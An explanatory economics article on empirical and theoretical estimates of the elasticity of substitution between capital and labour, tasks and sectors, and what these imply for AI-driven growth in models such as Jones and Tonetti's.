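# Empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks and sectors

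## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The inputs may be machines and workers, the products of two industries, or two steps in the same job. When one input becomes cheaper, firms tend to use more of it relative to the other, and σ is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 2% more robots per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

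Much of the economics of automation depends on the elasticity of substitution. Computers and AI make some kinds of work far cheaper while other kinds cost about what they did before. Total output may then rise almost as fast as the cheap work, or hardly at all, depending on how well the cheap work can replace the rest. The elasticity also determines how income is divided between workers and the owners of machines, which is the question economists first developed the concept to study.

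The British economist John Hicks introduced it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he asked how a growing stock of capital changes the split of national income between capital and labour. Joan Robinson arrived at the idea independently, and it is her version, a ratio of percentage changes, that later economists mostly adopted, as Chirinko (2008), in *σ*, recounts in a review of the estimates. For capital K and labour L, with prices P_K and P_L, it reads:

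σ = − d log(K/L) / d log(P_K/P_L)

The minus sign makes σ positive, since the use of an input rises when its price falls. P_L is the wage, and P_K is the rental price of capital, which is the cost of using a machine for a year, accounting for interest, wear and changes in the machine's price. Hicks pointed out that the measure is symmetric, so σ is the same whether capital replaces labour or labour replaces capital.

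### From shoes to petrol

At σ = 0, no substitution is possible. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models with AI, gives the examples of left and right shoes and of bicycle frames and wheels. Buyers use one left shoe per right shoe and two wheels per frame regardless of prices, so the scarcer part limits the number of usable pairs or bicycles.

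At the other extreme, σ is infinite. If two filling stations on opposite sides of a road sell the same petrol and one charges slightly less, all drivers will go to the cheaper one. The equivalent in production is a machine that can replace workers in a fixed ratio in everything they do, so firms use only whichever is cheaper for the same work.

The case σ = 1 is between these. A person with this elasticity might spend $20 a week on coffee and $20 on lunches regardless of what either costs. If the price of coffee halves, she drinks twice as much and still spends $20 on it. Economists call a production process with this property Cobb-Douglas, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who made it famous in 1928.

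Inputs are called complements here if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. Complements can still be partly substitutable. With σ = 0.5, for example, firms shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. The dividing line is one because when an input becomes relatively cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below one and rises if σ is above one.

### The CES formula

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In general σ can differ from one mix of inputs to another. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published a function in 1961 in which it does not, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, and according to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) it had an immediate effect on economic research. With machine input M and human input H:

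Y = [a·M^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a is a weight between zero and one on the machine input. The exponent ρ is a transformation of σ that is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches one the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = M^a·H^(1−a). Doubling both inputs always doubles output.

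HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* explains σ with a graph. Machines are on one axis and people on the other, and a line connects every mix that yields the same output. When σ is zero, the line is L-shaped, because extra machines without extra people add nothing. When σ is infinite, the line is straight. For values in between, the line is curved, and a sharper bend means a lower elasticity.

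The CES formula treats the elasticity of substitution as constant for convenience. Trammell and Korinek note that the true elasticity between capital and labour may be higher or lower when labour is abundant relative to capital than when it is scarce, and that it may drift over time. If the mix of inputs varied only modestly in the data, the estimate describes the elasticity near that mix. Using the CES formula for mixes that nobody has observed assumes that the elasticity is the same there.

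### How a cheaper input can lose income share

If machines become 1% cheaper relative to people, firms raise the ratio of machines to people by σ percent. Spending on machines relative to spending on people is the price ratio times the quantity ratio, so it changes by about σ − 1 percent. An input's income share is the fraction of total income, or equivalently of total cost, that goes to it. So when an input gets cheaper, its income share falls if σ is below one, stays the same if σ equals one, and rises if σ is above one.

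The rule can also be stated in terms of quantities, as Hicks did. If the supply of machines grows by 1% relative to people, their relative price has to fall by 1/σ percent before firms will use them all. With σ = 0.5 the price falls by 2%, so spending on machines falls relative to spending on people. Similarly, Groth (2015) states in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics* that as capital per worker grows, labour's share rises if the ratio of wages to the rental price of capital grows by a larger percentage than capital per worker does.

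For large changes the CES formula gives the exact result. In competitive markets firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit would bring. Taking the two marginal products from the formula and dividing one by the other gives the relative price:

P_M/P_H = [a/(1 − a)]·(M/H)^(−1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by M/H turns the left side into machine income over human income:

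machine income / human income = [a/(1 − a)]·(M/H)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The exponent on the right is ρ again, and its sign decides everything.

History has examples of elasticities both below and above one. Trammell and Korinek observe that food and other goods are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity below one), so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was much scarcer. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones (an elasticity above one), so they took a growing share of spending as the Industrial Revolution made them plentiful.

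The rule applies to effective quantities, so a machine that becomes twice as good counts as two machines. Economists call this kind of progress capital-augmenting, and they call progress that acts like adding workers labour-augmenting. With σ below one, better machines lower the income share of machines just as more machines do. The rule also assumes that the weight a stays fixed. When a firm uses machines for work that people used to do, the weight changes, and the machines' share can rise even though σ is below one. A change in income shares may reflect both effects, which is one reason economists cannot infer σ from income shares alone.

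### A thousand times more machines

One unit of machine input and one unit of human input, weighted equally (a = ½), produce an output of 1, and each input receives half of it, whatever σ is. Without the weights, the same two units would produce 0.5 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 2. Chirinko describes work that scales CES functions to a shared baseline so that functions with different elasticities can be compared.

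If machine input rises to 1,000 while human input stays at 1, output depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or about 2.0. At σ = 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and output is (0.5 × 31.6 + 0.5)², or about 266. The table adds the two extreme cases.

| σ | Output (from 1) | Price of a machine unit relative to a human unit (from 1) | Machines' income share (from 50%) | Total pay for human input |
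|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 2 times the start |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.1% | 4 times |
| 1 | 31.6 | 1/1,000 | 50% | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 | 1/32 | 97% | 16 times |
| Infinite | 500.5 | 1 | 99.9% | unchanged |

If σ = 0.5 and machines become a thousand times more plentiful, their price relative to human input falls by a factor of a million, so their owners receive about a thousandth of what people receive. Another thousandfold increase in machines would barely raise output, because the fixed human input caps it at 2.

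The last column shows that a falling share of income need not mean falling pay. At σ = 2, the human share falls from 50% to 3%, but total human pay rises sixteenfold because total income grows from 1 to 266. Hicks stated more generally that increasing one input always raises the combined absolute income of the others. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later, rewritten version of their survey, reaches the same result for wages when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. Neither result covers every kind of progress. Hicks allowed that a strongly labour-saving invention, which changes the method of production as well as the number of machines, could also reduce labour's absolute income.

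The debate about AI includes a similar thousandfold exercise. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that people could do around 34% of the tasks in American jobs remotely, and asks what would happen if AI did them all. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply to that analysis, reports its results for a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce. Output rises about 300 times if the elasticity between remote and other work is 10, and between 1.5 and 3 times if it is 0.5. The CES formula with a weight of 0.34 gives almost the same figures, 303 and 1.5. Raising σ from below one to above one, here from 0.5 to 10, multiplies the result by a hundred or more, while changing the weight has a much smaller effect.

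### One name for several quantities

Economists often write of "the" elasticity of substitution without saying which two inputs they mean. Research on automation often uses two units of analysis, tasks and sectors. A task is a unit of work needed for production, which people, machines or both can do. A sector is a group of firms with similar products, such as agriculture, car-making or retail trade. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of American growth, gives tilling the soil and planting the seed as examples of tasks in agriculture. These tasks remain even as the methods change. Farmers first tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite.

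A farm is enough to show at least four different elasticities:

- Between capital and labour, σ says how far farms as a whole move towards machinery when wages rise relative to its rental price. Estimating it takes data on wages, rental prices and the amounts of capital and labour in use.
- Between sectors, it says how far buyers shift from food to other things when food becomes dearer. The evidence is in prices and spending across industries, and the choices are largely those of consumers.
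- Between tasks, it says how far extra tilling can make up for too little planting. Common sense suggests not very far. The data have to separate one kind of work from another, which ordinary company accounts seldom do.
- Between a person and a machine within one task, it says how well a tractor replaces a man with a spade at tilling. Here the answer is plainly "very well", and the relevant evidence compares the cost and output of each at the same job.

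All four elasticities can have quite different values on the same farm, so an estimate of one can't stand in for another. Suppose someone measured how well tractors replace spades, got 2, and used that value for substitution between tilling and planting, where the true value might be 0.5. They would expect a thousandfold gain in tilling to multiply the harvest by 266, when an elasticity of 0.5 implies that the harvest would only about double.

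Jones and Tonetti use several elasticities of substitution in a single model. They assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, and that the elasticity across tasks, σ, is 0.3. The elasticity between capital and labour as a whole lies between these two values. It is above 0.3 because when machines become cheaper, firms move more tasks from people to machines as well as using more machine input in the tasks that machines already do. Jones and Tonetti defend the 0.3 partly by arguing that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour put an upper limit on it. This inference is legitimate, but it depends on the model.

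Even for one pair of inputs, the estimated elasticity depends on which adjustments the data can capture. Hicks listed three: consumers can switch to products that use more of the cheaper input, firms can adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and the new prices can prompt a search for new methods. A study of a single factory does not capture the first, and a study of a few years may miss most of the third. According to Chirinko, the field's central difficulty is that the data reflect short-run behaviour, while theories of growth concern the elasticity after firms have had time to adjust.

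With more than two inputs, the elasticity of substitution has no single definition. HET Website lists three, and the same pair of inputs can be substitutes under one and complements under another (here, complements have an elasticity below zero rather than below one). The usual many-input CES function avoids the problem by assuming that every pair has the same σ. A model with hundreds of tasks and one cross-task elasticity therefore treats planting and bookkeeping as equally good substitutes for tilling.

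## Why an elasticity below one makes unautomated tasks a bottleneck

When machines became a thousand times more plentiful at σ = 0.5, the fixed human input limited total output however fast the number of machines grew, which made it a bottleneck, or weak link. If the elasticity of substitution across tasks is below one, any task that machines have not taken over can limit the output of a whole economy in the same way.

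In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named his model of weak links after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a car. Some of the car's parts could probably handle 300 miles an hour, but the weaker parts limit its top speed.

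### The task model

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They started from William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth, perhaps including many services, expand. Growth then depends less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, the same thing happens to tasks as machines gradually take them over.

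Jones and Tonetti developed the model further in 2026. Output Y is a CES combination of many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one:

Y = [Σ α_i·Y_i^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y_i = k_i·K_i + h_i·L_i

Here K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to task i, k_i and h_i are how much of the task one machine or one worker gets done, and α_i is the task's weight. A firm automates a task, switching from workers to machines, when machines do it more cheaply, which happens when the rental price divided by k_i is below the wage divided by h_i.

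Because σ is below one, ρ is negative. A task with very large output therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks make up nearly all of it. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would depend only on the remaining task.

In this model, automation spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. Jones and Tonetti work out the simplest case, in which people are equally good at every task and machines are equally good at every task they can do. If machines do a share β of the tasks, production is a CES function of capital and labour in which labour is multiplied by (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)) and capital by (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5, a rise in β from 50% to 75% raises the labour multiplier from 4 to 16 and lowers the capital multiplier from 4 to about 1.8. Automation is therefore labour-augmenting, although its immediate effect is to replace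 workers.

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, which can cancel out the decline that better machines cause. Aghion, Jones and Jones give conditions under which growth stays steady and capital's share stays constant and well below 100%, even when machines do nearly everything. This is one explanation of how firms could automate for a century without an obvious break in growth or income shares.

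Aghion, Jones and Jones took the productivity of machines and workers at each task as constant and the pace of automation as given. In the newer model, both productivities vary across tasks and over time, and firms decide what to automate.

### The gain from infinitely productive machines

Jones and Tonetti use the model to calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. The result depends only on σ and s, those tasks' current share of total cost.

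Divide the tasks into an automated group A and a remaining group R:

Y^ρ = α_A·Y_A^ρ + α_R·Y_R^ρ

In competitive markets the cost share of each group equals its term divided by the whole sum, so the remaining group's share is

1 − s = α_R·(Y_R/Y)^ρ

Now let Y_A go to infinity. Its term vanishes because ρ is negative, which leaves Y_new = α_R^(1/ρ)·Y_R. Dividing by the old output gives

Y_new/Y = [α_R·(Y_R/Y)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

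For a small cost share, the gain is roughly s times σ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5 this is just s, so unlimited output of something that makes up 2% of the economy raises GDP by about 2%. Automated tasks also end up with no share of income at all. (The income share of computers has fallen since 2000, and Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that σ is below one.)

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, at one third of GDP, on the rough assumption that half of all pay goes to such work. The table shows the formula's results for both shares, and for an economy in which automated tasks account for 95% of costs.

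| σ | Exponent σ/(1−σ) | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.2 | 38 | 5 × 10^11 |

*Output after infinite automation, as a multiple of output before.*

At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good software adds less than 1% to GDP, and infinitely good cognitive work adds 19% (they print 18%). These are one-time increases in the level of output. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good cognitive work adds 50%. If that increase took a decade, it would add four or five percentage points to annual growth during the decade and none afterward.

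### Where the freed workers go

These gains are small partly because the formula holds the set of automated tasks fixed and assumes that free cognitive work has no effect on the discovery of new ideas. It also holds fixed the output of the remaining tasks, Y_R. In the cognitive case, this means that half the labour force, measured by pay, stops working and does not move to the remaining tasks.

Suppose instead that the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. In the simplest case, people initially do all the work and are equally good at every task. A fraction 1 − s of them do the remaining tasks before automation and all of them do afterwards, so Y_R rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Multiplying this by the earlier gain raises the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), the exponent on labour in Jones and Tonetti's simplest case above.

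This is too generous for cognitive work. Freed workers would double the labour available for the remaining human tasks, but the number of machines doing the other third of the economy's work would not increase at the same time. Putting twice the labour and the same capital into the CES formula gives the middle row below.

| Output after automating cognitive work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
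| Freed workers produce nothing | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| They move to the remaining human tasks | 1.48 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| All remaining tasks, including those of machines, get 50% more input | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.1 |

At σ = 0.3, automation alone raises output by 19%. Moving workers to other work raises the gain to 48%, so the move adds more than the automation itself. When tasks are poor substitutes, a large supply of cheap cognitive work adds little by itself, and most of the benefit comes from having more people do the work that is still scarce. This assumes that an accountant is as productive on a building site or in a nursing home as the people already working there. Retraining would take time, and some people would never be as good at the new work, so the gain in the first years would be nearer the top row. Investment in more machines would later push it towards the bottom row.

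### How far below one

Knowing that σ is below one doesn't settle much. The exponent σ/(1 − σ) rises slowly at first and then without limit as σ approaches one. For software this hardly matters, since the gain is small at any value in the table except 0.9. For 95% of tasks it decides almost everything. Output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at 0.5. At 0.9 it rises by a factor of 500 billion, although the tasks are still complements and people still do 5% of them. (The calculation treats 95% of tasks as 95% of costs.)

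Economists have used values across much of this range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use an elasticity across tasks of between 0.5 and 0.67. At 0.67, automating 95% of tasks would raise output 400-fold, over a hundred times the gain at 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti have changed their value of σ. The baseline is 0.5 in their slides from 9 January 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*, and 0.3 in the March version of the paper. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports 0.2. An article by Charles Jones in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* seems to use 0.2 as well. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates there that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of all inputs, which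 matches the formula for s = 1/2 at σ = 0.2. GDP would rise by 35% at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti apply the model to American data to see whether it fits history. They cover private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software) from 1987 to 2017. They want to explain growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs doesn't account for. TFP growth in private business averaged 1.2% a year.

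In their model the act of automating a task adds nothing to TFP. Firms switch to machines at the moment when machines and people cost the same, so nobody saves anything on that day. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people mostly don't. TFP growth is therefore

(growth in people's productivity and everything else) + (capital's income share) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

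Standard data do not measure how fast machines and people improve at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer this from labour-augmenting productivity growth, which was 2.3% a year in private business. Part of that growth comes from workers concentrating on fewer tasks, and this part equals 1/(1 − σ) times the automation rate, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The automation rate was 1.7%, so with an elasticity of σ = 0.3, concentration accounts for 2.4 percentage points of growth and leaves −0.1 for people's own improvement and everything else. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed TFP growth.

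The words "at least" depend on the assumption that the tasks firms automate next have above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as large calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about a decade. A sector's automated share is the average over its tasks. For private business, the share rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In their printed instructions for the motor industry, Jones and Tonetti ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated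 each task, which is presumably left over from the agriculture prompt. In a disclaimer in the January version of their paper, they call the ChatGPT measure the key weak link in their results.

With these numbers they estimate how much growth the country would have lost if firms had never automated another task after 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did, and capital's income share would have dropped to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Agriculture would have lost 28%. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, the loss would have been 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers.

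The results for private business under other assumptions are:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's improvement and everything else, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by stopping in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

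A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The broad conclusion that most productivity growth depended on giving machines new tasks holds over this range of σ. It is much more sensitive to error in the ChatGPT measure. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the data no longer show that machines improved noticeably faster than people. In the equations, σ and the automation rate appear only together, as the rate divided by 1 − σ, and halving the rate changes this quantity more than lowering σ from 0.3 to zero would.

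The accounting also can't show that σ is 0.3, because Jones and Tonetti assume that value. The accounting's main use is to supply numbers for simulations of the future.

### Simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. In what they call a flywheel, better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending.

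Jones and Tonetti run the model with two calibrations. In the slower one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the faster one, the gap is 9.5 points, the figure for the computer industry, so in effect every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have. In both, people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection.

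Each speed has three versions, which differ in the tasks machines can eventually do. In the first, machines take over every task by some date. In the second, which is the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, people keep 3% of tasks forever. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks seem likely to stay with people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

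| Tasks left to people | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Growth explodes, but well after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| A share shrinking towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| 3% forever | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

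At the slower speed, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady 2% growth. At the faster speed, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The equations produce "infinite income" when growth keeps accelerating. No real economy would reach that point, and by the date the equations give for it, the model no longer usefully describes the economy.

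*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides dated 1 May 2026, updates these results. In the slow case, where history continues, income in 2060 is 15% above the old trend. In the faster case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income is 3.2 times what the old trend would have given. The slow case has changed little from the January paper, which used σ = 0.5 and put 2060 income at 19% above trend. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the same past growth each time, so a change in σ comes with offsetting changes in other numbers, such as how fast machines improve.

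The distant future is much more sensitive to σ. Whether growth in the baseline settles down or explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the flywheel feeds on itself. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth rate of total output

If Φ is below one, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate, and if Φ is above one, growth explodes. For private business, the approximation gives Φ = (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98. The exact calculation gives 0.95, which produces the 19% growth rate when the population grows 1% a year. By the same approximation, Φ passes one when σ is about 0.32, so the slower calibration is very close to the threshold. In January, that calibration used σ = 0.5 and had Φ = 1.4, which implied that growth would eventually explode.

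For computers, Φ is 2.06. A simple equation with this Φ and the same initial growth would reach infinity in 23 years, but the full model takes about 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, since the explosion can't happen until machines have taken over nearly all of the remaining tasks. Jones also says in a working paper with the same title as the slides that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have gone.

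### If machines do every task

The bottleneck disappears at any value of σ once machines can do every task. While people still do some of the tasks, those tasks stay scarce because investment can add machines but not workers. If machines do everything, doubling their number doubles the output of every task, and therefore total output. Output becomes Y = B·K, where K is the stock of machines and B is output per machine. The elasticity still affects B, but it no longer caps output.

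The economy can then grow by using machines to build machines. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, a unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year (B), the economy invests 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If B doubles, capital grows by 11% a year, and if B doubles again, by 27%. With B rising continually, the growth rate has no upper limit.

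Automating the last 5% of tasks therefore has a different kind of effect from raising the automated share from 90% to 95%. With σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines at 95% of tasks raise output 3.6-fold, after which output grows only as fast as people improve. Once machines do the last 5% too, growth can be explosive even with the same low elasticity. So two people can agree on σ and still expect very different futures. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. The post expects that around 2030.

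In this model, "every task" covers everything that production needs, and capital and labour are the only inputs. Real production also needs land and raw materials, and Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more of these. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to be inputs like energy. If machines took over all human work but some natural resource stayed fixed, doubling the machines would no longer double output, and the ceiling on output would depend on the elasticity of substitution between machines and that resource.

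## Estimates for capital and labour

Jones and Tonetti defend their cross-task elasticity of 0.3 with estimates of a different elasticity, the one between capital and labour as a whole. Economists have published thousands of these estimates since the 1960s. About three-quarters lie between zero and one, but Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) write in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* that a researcher can find some support for any value between 0 and 1.5. Much of the disagreement arises because wages, machine prices and technology all change together, and nobody observes the technology directly.

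### The basic regression

The CES relation between prices and quantities holds for effective units of each input. Let A_K be the productivity of a unit of capital and A_L the productivity of a unit of labour. K machines then supply A_K·K effective units, and each effective unit costs P_K/A_K. Putting these into the CES formula for relative prices, taking logarithms and solving for capital per worker gives

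log(K/L) = constant + σ·log(P_L/P_K) + (σ − 1)·log(A_K/A_L)

P_L/P_K is the wage relative to the rental price of capital. Growth in A_K is capital-augmenting progress, and growth in A_L is labour-augmenting progress. If the last term were constant, the equation would be a straight line. An economist could then collect data on K/L and P_L/P_K for many years, industries or countries, fit the line and estimate σ from its slope. If capital per worker is 5% higher wherever relative wages are 10% higher, σ is about 0.5.

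Subtracting log(P_L/P_K) from both sides gives a version in income shares:

log(capital income/labour income) = constant + (σ − 1)·[log(P_L/P_K) + log(A_K/A_L)]

The slope is now σ − 1, so if income shares don't respond to relative prices, σ is one. (Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses the same link between prices and shares to test whether growth is about to accelerate.)

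Many studies use an equation for only one input. With P as the price of output, the equation for capital is

log(Y/K) = constant + σ·log(P_K/P) + (1 − σ)·log(A_K)

The equation for labour has the same form, with the wage in place of the rental price. In theory σ is the same in both equations, but estimates from the labour equation tend to be higher.

Wages are fairly easy to observe, but rental prices are not, because firms own most of their machines. Economists have to construct the rental price from the price of new machines, interest rates, depreciation and taxes. Random errors in the constructed price flatten the fitted line, which biases the estimate of σ towards zero. The unobserved productivity term is a bigger problem, because better price data would not remove it.

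### Why the same data fit many elasticities

Suppose capital per worker grows by 3% a year while the income shares of capital and labour stay constant. Constant shares mean that wages must also rise by 3% a year relative to the rental price. In growth rates, the regression equation becomes

3 = σ·3 + (σ − 1)·(growth of A_K − growth of A_L)

If progress is neutral, meaning that A_K and A_L grow at the same rate, the last term is zero and σ must be 1. But σ = 0.5 fits equally well if labour-augmenting progress is 3 percentage points a year faster than capital-augmenting progress. Relative prices then account for 1.5 points of the growth in capital per worker, and the productivity gap accounts for the other 1.5.

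The same 3-point lead also fits σ = 0.2 and σ = 2. With that lead, effective capital and effective labour grow at the same rate, so their ratio never changes. Economists can't learn how easily one input replaces the other unless that ratio changes.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, showed that this holds generally. Even a perfect record of output, inputs and marginal products does not determine σ, however many years it covers, because a different value would fit the same record under some other path of technology.

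Real data have the same problem. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) gives annual growth rates for the American private sector from 1987 to 2021. Capital per worker grew by 1.7%, wages relative to the rental price of capital by 0.9%, and TFP by 0.58%. TFP growth is the average of capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting growth, weighted by income shares (41% for capital and 59% for labour). For any σ other than one, these figures are enough to calculate both rates.

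| If σ is | Capital-augmenting growth (% a year) | Labour-augmenting growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

*Each row fits the same average growth in inputs, prices and output.*

Assuming neutral progress gives an estimate of 1.9 for σ. If σ is instead 0.5, each unit of capital must have become less productive by almost 1% a year. Young calculates that σ must be above 1.38 for both capital and labour to have become more productive.

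To choose between the rows, economists need either an assumption about technology or changes in wages and machine prices that are unrelated to technology.

### Assuming a path for technology

In 1976 Ernst Berndt made the simplest assumption, that progress is neutral, and found an elasticity of one for the United States. The 3% example shows how he could get this result even if the true elasticity were lower: when income shares are stable and the economist rules out any difference between A_K and A_L, only σ = 1 fits. In 2004 Pol Antràs argued that assuming neutral progress had pushed estimates towards one. A 2014 draft of Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* reports that Antràs and a later team that also allowed for biased progress found values between 0.5 and 0.9.

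The usual way to allow for bias is to assume that A_L/A_K grows at a steady rate. This adds a time trend to the regression, which absorbs the steady growth in capital per worker, so the estimate of σ comes from departures from the trend. Suppose relative wages and capital per worker both usually grow by 3% a year. If relative wages grow by 4% a year for a decade and capital per worker grows by 3.5%, an extra percentage point of growth in relative wages has brought an extra half point of growth in capital per worker, and σ is 0.5.

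This method works only if technology changes steadily. If firms automate faster in the same decade that wages rise faster, the regression cannot separate the effect of automation from ordinary substitution. Departures from a trend may also be too brief for firms to replace their equipment, so the estimate may be closer to a short-run elasticity than a long-run one.

Estimating several equations together makes fuller use of the data. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested this approach on simulated data, where they knew the true elasticity. Estimating the production function jointly with the equations for capital and labour recovered the elasticity better than using a single equation, especially when they normalised the production function. Normalising means measuring every variable relative to a baseline,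 such as its average over the sample. The weight on capital then equals capital's income share at the baseline, which leaves one fewer unknown to estimate.

Joint estimation still needs an assumption about how A_K and A_L change over time. Oberfield and Raval are more pessimistic, concluding from the same simulations that the true elasticity is hard to recover even when the assumptions hold. Young objects that the method relies on productivity and input ratios returning to a trend after a shock. In his tests on American industries they do not, which undermines estimates based on the levels of these variables.

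Young therefore works with annual growth rates. His data cover capital, labour and bought-in inputs in 61 private industries from 1987 to 2021. He assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of these inputs are unrelated to each other. Each candidate value of σ implies a different history of productivity shocks in every industry, and Young in effect looks for the value under which unrelated shocks best explain the data.

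He estimates twelve versions of the model, which differ in how they group the inputs and in whether each elasticity is above or below one. In the two versions that fit best, the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.43 and 0.47. In both, labour-augmenting productivity rises by 1.6% to 1.7% a year, while capital-augmenting productivity falls by 1.0% to 1.3%. With the same grouping of inputs but σ above one, the estimates are between 1.5 and 1.6 and the fit is clearly worse.

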